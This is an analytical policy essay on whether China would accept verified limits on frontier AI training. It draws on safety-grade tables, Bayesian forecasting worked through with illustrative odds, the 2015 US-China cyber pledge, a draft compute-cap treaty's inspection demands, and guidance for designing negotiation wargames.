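Chinese companies have also made one international promise that outsiders can check, the Seoul company commitments, which gave signatories until the French summit of February 2025 to publish their risk frameworks. Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, was the only original Chinese signatory, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Zhipu had still not published a framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index.

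The institute asks a panel of seven experts to grade leading AI companies on their safety practices. One of them, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. A perfect score is 4.3.

| Company | Country | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
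| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | United States | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | United States | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The three leading American companies score at least twice as high as any Chinese one, but xAI falls between Alibaba and DeepSeek. Mistral, another Seoul signatory, comes last. The reviewers tell it to publish a full framework too, so Chinese companies are not the only ones to have broken the Seoul promise. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not share the results, which gives the panel little basis for crediting those tests.

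The reviewers think the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. They describe Z.ai's reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" toward extreme risks. This may be less discouraging for a negotiator than it sounds, because companies that do little more than the state requires would probably obey a state limit on frontier models, if there were one. The American companies have published more, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger line, and some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do.

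Several people whom Asia Society's researchers met in Shanghai said American chip controls left Chinese laboratories with too little computing power for safety testing. That may well be true of testing, but a safety framework is a document, and Zhipu could have published one without more chips.

In August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It gave the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws as the reason. Chinese developers compete partly by letting anyone download their models, so even a short delay gave rivals an opening. OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter. They require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, whereas Z.ai planned a temporary restriction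 followed by open release, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

The GLM-5.3 delay comes closest to the restraint expected under the Party-survival argument, but it was brief, and as far as the public record shows, the company chose it without an order from the state. It still makes the strict form of the refusal view harder to defend, because a Chinese developer put caution ahead of speed and Beijing allowed it.

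Beijing is also acquiring a tool that could limit dangerous AI models. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. Within days a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but Beijing would have more say over who runs them on their own servers. The controls have an obvious commercial motive, which is to keep valuable technology at home. If officials refused to register a model because it could help someone attack hospitals, that would be the first clear case of the state limiting a dangerous capability.

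### How much Beijing would have to give up

Beijing may have few limits on powerful models because it has little interest in building the most powerful ones. Lu Chuanying writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He contrasts an American focus on ever better models with a Chinese focus on spreading AI through industry and public services. The state's "AI+" plan fits his description. According to Lee, it aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government that measures success this way should find a cap on the largest training runs fairly easy to accept.

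Other evidence suggests that China follows the frontier as closely as its chips allow. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have both named AGI as a goal. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAIC* (2026), it soon ranked third on one index of model performance, behind two Anthropic models. Having a company that close to the frontier suggests that China is interested in it, but Moonshot's ambition is not necessarily the Politburo's, and CNAS concludes that China has several motives at once.

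The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because adoption depends on good models. An agent that makes a mistake every ten steps will not reach 90 per cent adoption, and newer models tend to make fewer mistakes. How much a limit would affect Beijing therefore depends on where it is set. A cap above what Chinese companies can train with their present chips would not affect them until they got more chips. If the cap were below the size of Kimi K3, factories could still use existing models, but Moonshot could not train its next one.

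Copying American models could further reduce what China would give up in a mutual halt. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners in a congressional investigation found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, an accusation that Beijing calls groundless. If the committee is right, a mutual halt would suit China unusually well, because its developers could keep learning from existing American models while American development stopped.

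On that reasoning, Beijing should have welcomed the September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would need China's cooperation. According to Lee, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

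This is the closest China comes in the record to refusing limits, and it counts against the idea that Beijing has little to lose. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China asks for a pause itself after falling behind. But Amodei could not commit the United States to anything, and Trump was denouncing efforts to constrain AI that same month. Beijing therefore gave up no available deal by rejecting the proposal, which it may have seen as a leading company's attempt to keep its lead. An offer from the American government, with the same terms for both sides, would have been harder to dismiss.

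Such an offer will likely become harder for Beijing to accept over time. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, and Chinese chipmakers are working to relieve the chip shortage that now partly restricts AI development, as a cap would. A limit that Beijing could accept with little sacrifice in 2026 might stop something it badly wants a few years later.

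## How far the record should change a forecast

A forecaster has to turn evidence of this kind into a probability. In 1967 the CIA began studying methods for doing this, including one based on Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes the version its analysts used. An analyst starts with the odds that a hypothesis is true. For each new event, the analyst judges only the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the event would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If an event is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, even if the event seems dramatic.

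The method needs a precise question. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes using it in the 1970s to forecast war in the Middle East, and says the outcomes must be specific and mutually exclusive. "Is Beijing open to an agreement?" is too vague. A workable question is whether Beijing would sign if Washington formally offered, within the next two years, an equal cap on the training of frontier models, with inspectors in both countries' datacentres. People who hold the willingness view would say yes. Most who hold the refusal view would say no, as would most who hold the selective view, unless the offer included chips.

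### A worked example

All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster starts at 40 per cent, which is odds of 2 to 3, or 0.67.

A Beijing willing to accept inspectors would almost certainly have signed a general declaration such as Bletchley, say 95 per cent of the time, but an unwilling one would probably have signed too, say 80 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 80, or 1.19. The delegation's conduct in Geneva, where it showed little interest in runaway AI and a good deal in chips, fits an unwilling government better. If a willing Beijing would act this way 40 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 80 per cent, the ratio is 0.5. A willing government would be more likely to make the Lima pledge, say 80 per cent against 50, which gives a ratio of 1.6.

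| Evidence | If Beijing would accept | If it would not | Ratio | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 40% |
| Summit signature | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 44% |
| Geneva stance | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 28% |
| Lima pledge | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 39% |
| Hypothetical offer to accept inspections | 30% | 2% | 15 | 90% |

Two years of diplomacy leave the forecast almost unchanged. The three ratios multiply to 0.95, because those for Geneva and Lima nearly cancel out and the one for the summit signature is close to 1. Schweitzer gives a similar example, in which an Israeli minister describes his country's economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks the remark is 99 per cent probable if Israel is planning an attack and 80 per cent probable if it is not, so the remark raises the estimated chance of an attack only from 10 per cent to 12.

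Beijing has not made the kind of offer described in the last row of the table. Even if it is willing to reach an agreement, the chance of such an offer might be only 30 per cent, since it has military secrets in or near its datacentres and might prefer to wait for Washington to go first. But an unwilling government would hardly ever make one, so a single offer would outweigh everything else in the table.

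### Which judgement matters most

The forecaster can change one number at a time and see how far the answer moves.

| Change to the example | After the record of 2023 to 2025 | After an offer to accept inspections as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 90% |
| Start at 10% | 10% | 61% |
| Start at 60% | 59% | 96% |
| Geneva counts for nothing (ratio 1) | 56% | 95% |
| Lima counts for nothing (ratio 1) | 28% | 86% |
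| An unwilling Beijing would offer inspections 10% of the time, not 2% | 39% | 66% |

Without an inspection offer, a forecast depends mostly on its starting point. Two people who begin at 10 and 60 per cent and agree about every event will end at 10 and 59. It would be more useful for them to debate where to start. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. Saddam Hussein's Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed that the United States would exploit them to overthrow the regime. In the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside. This history is a reason to start well below 40 per cent, and the same would be true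 of a forecast about Washington.

Once Beijing has offered inspections, the forecast is most sensitive to the 2 per cent, which may be too low. A government that expected Washington to refuse inspectors in its own datacentres could gain credit by offering to admit them to China's, without ever having to let them in. Raising the figure to 10 per cent cuts the forecast from 90 to 66 per cent. Admitting inspectors would be much harder to fake than offering to, so a forecaster should reserve a ratio as high as 15 for actual admission.

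The CIA tried the method in 1969, when six analysts estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would attack China within a month. According to Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, their first estimates ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Beijing that September, one analyst thought the trip irrelevant and another thought it a strong sign that there would be no war. No attack came, and five of the six had reached lower estimates of the chance of war with the method than by intuition. Fisk valued the method as an accounting system because it recorded which event had changed whose mind, but he did not conclude that it forecasts better in general. People who disagree about Beijing could use it in the same way, by writing down their ratios for Geneva and Lima and comparing them.

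### Where the arithmetic can mislead

China backed five of the eight main civilian texts from the summits and the United Nations. If a forecaster gives each of the five a ratio of 1.19, the forecast after Geneva and Lima comes out at 56 per cent instead of 39. But all five probably reflect one policy of supporting general texts that require little, and anyone who knew about the policy after the first signature could have predicted most of the rest. For this reason, Fisk's analysts counted overlapping events as one. The same caution applies to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, collects Chinese official statements, including Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 and one by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos in January 2025. Officials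 repeat an agreed line, so each further statement adds little evidence.

The hypothesis that Beijing would not accept a limit also covers several possibilities, including a government that would sign nothing and one that would sign any pledge that required little of it. Zlotnick warns that analysts tend to move from one version to another as evidence arrives, until nothing can surprise them. A sceptic who expected Beijing to refuse every pledge should have found the Lima pledge surprising. One who has since decided that Beijing signs pledges that require little of it will put the probability of Lima near 80 per cent on either hypothesis, which makes the likelihood ratio 1 and the forecast 28 per cent. Both sceptics may be honest, but the second has to explain why the Lima pledge required little of Beijing without relying on the fact that Beijing signed it.

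Evidence about a government's policy also goes out of date. Soviet leaders said in the summer of 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, and Zlotnick points out that nobody should treat such an assurance as a permanent commitment. The Geneva stance dates from May 2024, two years before Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. A forecaster in December 2026 could reasonably move the stance's ratio most of the way back to 1, but would then also have to count newer events, including the foreign ministry's dismissal of Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

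The Chinese stance at Geneva may also have differed from what the Americans remember. Suppose that disappointed American officials would have described the Chinese as uninterested 80 per cent of the time if the Chinese really were uninterested, and 40 per cent of the time if they were not. The probability of the officials' report is then 56 per cent if Beijing is willing and 72 per cent if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities rises from 0.5 to 0.78, which raises the final forecast from 39 per cent to 50, a larger change than any summit signature makes.

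Beijing's silence about inspections should barely change the forecast, because no government is publicly known to have formally offered China a verified limit on frontier AI between 2023 and 2025. The most detailed offer, a draft treaty of November 2025, came from a private institute. Schweitzer recognises that the absence of an event can be evidence, but it is weak evidence when the event was unlikely either way. If a willing Beijing would volunteer inspections only 3 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one 0.5 per cent, the fact that it has not done so lowers the forecast from 39 per cent to 38. If Washington had made a formal offer and Beijing had ignored it for a year, the forecast should have fallen to something like 10 per cent.

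Schweitzer also advises never assigning a probability of zero. A reader who was certain that Beijing would refuse every limit on AI would still be certain after Chinese officials had shown inspectors around a datacentre.

### The pledge of 2015

Washington would want to forecast whether Beijing would keep an agreement as well as whether it would sign one. The best-studied case of China making the United States a specific pledge about technology, and of what followed, is the agreement on commercial hacking that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015. Each government pledged not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. They also set up a dialogue, due to meet twice a year, to review how well each answered the other's requests for help, according to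 the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

Beijing made the pledge under pressure. That summer, news reports suggested that Washington was about to impose sanctions on Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials, which would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. According to *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (Segal 2022), testimony to a congressional commission, the security company FireEye counted about 60 network break-ins a month by the Chinese groups it tracked in February 2013, and fewer than ten in May 2016.

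The fall had begun before the pledge, so it may not have been compliance. China was reorganising its military hackers at the time, and some of those who remained may have become harder to detect. By 2018 commercial espionage had resumed. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*.

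They offer two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have taken diplomatic credit for a change it had already planned, moving its hacking from easily detected army units to more skilled teams at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept its word until the Trump administration's tariffs and restrictions on Chinese technology companies left it with little to gain from doing so. In 2015 Chinese attacks increased in Southeast Asia while they fell in America, which suggests that the restraint depended on relations with Washington.

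The wording of the 2015 Obama-Xi cyber pledge makes it hard to settle whether Beijing kept it. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, notes that neither president said where commercial hacking ended and security hacking began. Beijing could regard stealing the design of a chip with military uses as a security matter. Burke also suggests that Xi may have seen the pledge as a personal understanding that lapsed when Obama left office. *Careful what you wish for*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, finds fairly limited evidence of intrusions since 2015 that blatantly broke the agreement's terms. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) reads a US counterintelligence report as implying that the pledge may have had its intended effect.

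The pledge probably reduced one kind of theft for two or three years, but nobody knows by how much. A forecaster could account for this by multiplying the chance that Beijing signs an agreement by the chance that it then complies. If Beijing has a 39 per cent chance of signing and a 50 per cent chance of then complying for five years, the chance of a lasting limit is about 20 per cent, before allowing for the chance that Washington abandons the agreement first. The 50 per cent is a guess, and inspections should raise it because they shorten the time in which a cheat can profit.

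Outsiders could at least monitor compliance with the cyber pledge, because the hacking victims were American companies and security firms such as FireEye examined their networks and published the results. An article in Lawfare argues that such evidence of good faith from private firms can itself encourage governments to comply. A secret AI training run would leave no victim's network to examine, so a limit on AI would need its own monitors.

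### What a verified limit would ask of Beijing

The draft treaty that MIRI researchers wrote in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is detailed enough to serve as a test offer. The researchers say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept it. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require an international body to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies could keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10²³ operations.

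Beijing would first have to give up its companies' next models. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the level at which the ban would apply. The draft lists the loss of America's lead among the ban's drawbacks, but a Chinese negotiator could object that the best existing models are American and would stay in use, while Chinese companies would lose the right to build something better.

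The second demand would require anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth, to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running without a break would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could avoid the monitoring but would still struggle to break the ban. To declare every larger cluster, Beijing would have to disclose what its army and security services own, and perhaps which chips reached China in breach of American export controls.

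Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because nobody can yet reliably check remotely what a chip is doing. The draft envisages tamper-resistant monitoring devices on the chips, which would allow fewer visits. Beijing may like these devices even less than inspections. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes Chinese concern that the conditions Washington attaches to chip sales could allow tampering or backdoors. Both governments would want a part in designing any such device.

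The hardest demand for the Communist Party to accept may be the monitoring of researchers. Better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two thirds each year, so a cap on computation alone would soon stop working. The draft therefore bans some research, and governments would use interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes to monitor the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do it. Beijing would have to tolerate Chinese scientists reporting their employers, perhaps the state itself, to a body that includes Americans.

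In return, American companies would stop too, under the same inspections. China would sit beside the United States on the council that ran the agreement, and its factories and hospitals could keep their AI, which might satisfy a leadership that believed in the danger. The draft also has a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building. The Carnegie Endowment proposes something even weaker, in which each country takes its own safety measures in parallel. Beijing could start either of these without letting anyone into a datacentre, so accepting one would be much weaker evidence than accepting the full draft.

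### Writing Beijing's answer into a scenario

A single overall forecast is a poor guide for a scenario writer. Suppose a writer thinks Beijing has a 70 per cent chance of accepting the draft in favourable conditions and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, and that favourable conditions have a one in four chance of arising. The overall forecast is 25 per cent (0.25 × 70 plus 0.75 × 10), but the chance in any one scenario is either 70 or 10 per cent. A writer who has Beijing refuse in every scenario, because the overall forecast is below 50 per cent, will be wrong 70 per cent of the time when conditions are favourable.

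Conditions like these change what Beijing wants, whereas the Lima pledge was evidence of what it already wanted. Zlotnick makes the same distinction about President Kennedy's warnings against putting missiles in Cuba. An analyst might raise the odds of a shipment because such warnings seem more likely if missiles are on their way, but Kennedy issued them to make shipments less likely. When an event can influence the outcome, Zlotnick advises analysts to judge directly how much it would shift the odds. Scenario writers can do that for four conditions, stating each one before anybody makes Beijing an offer.

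| Condition | What to decide in advance | Why it might change Beijing's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead | China behind, level or leading, and what each side believes about it | A limit helps the follower most, and a leader gives up more |
| Export controls | In force, newly tightened or part of the bargain | Beijing may see a limit as a second way to hold it back |
| A recent incident | Whose model failed, who suffered, and whether both sides believe the account | Fear of loss of control gives both governments a reason to stop |
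| The terms | Who inspects whom, who wrote the rules, and which stage comes first | Beijing gives up far more under the full draft than under parallel steps |

The first condition is more complicated than it looks. CNAS warns that its phases of competition may blur together, because AGI might arrive gradually or out of sight. Organisers could give the two teams different intelligence estimates of who is winning and see whether an offer still stands.

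Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, says China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", in a May 2026 commentary that AI Safety in China summarised. Asia Society expects concerns about access and verification to cause problems even in the current dialogue. It would therefore be useful to compare two runs in which the draft sets the same limits and only its authorship changes, with Washington presenting it in one and both governments writing it in the other.

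Someone should play China, preferably a specialist who reads Chinese official sources, working with colleagues. A foreign ministry official, an economic planner and a security chief would disagree about inspectors, and the American team should have to wait while they argue. The Chinese team also needs secrets, such as an undeclared military cluster, and the right to make a counter-offer. Before play starts, each member could write down the chance of accepting the draft under each set of conditions. Comparing those figures with what the team does would show whether playing the game changed the members' minds or they only acted out opinions they already held.

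Organisers should then play out both acceptance and refusal, whichever the Chinese team chooses. If Beijing accepts, the next move might come two years later, when inspectors find an undeclared cluster and the Chinese team says it belongs to a hospital. The American team should also face a company that wants to break the cap and a new president who never liked it. If Beijing refuses, the American team should have to find out why, since it would need to respond differently to a demand for chips, a fear of spies and a plan to win the race.

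Comparing the two branches is useful even without knowing what Beijing would do. If the American players recommend protecting power grids and tracking chips in both, the government can start on those without settling the question. If they recommend a crash programme in one branch and a treaty in the other, the advice depends on an assumption about Beijing, which the government could easily test by making a formal offer.
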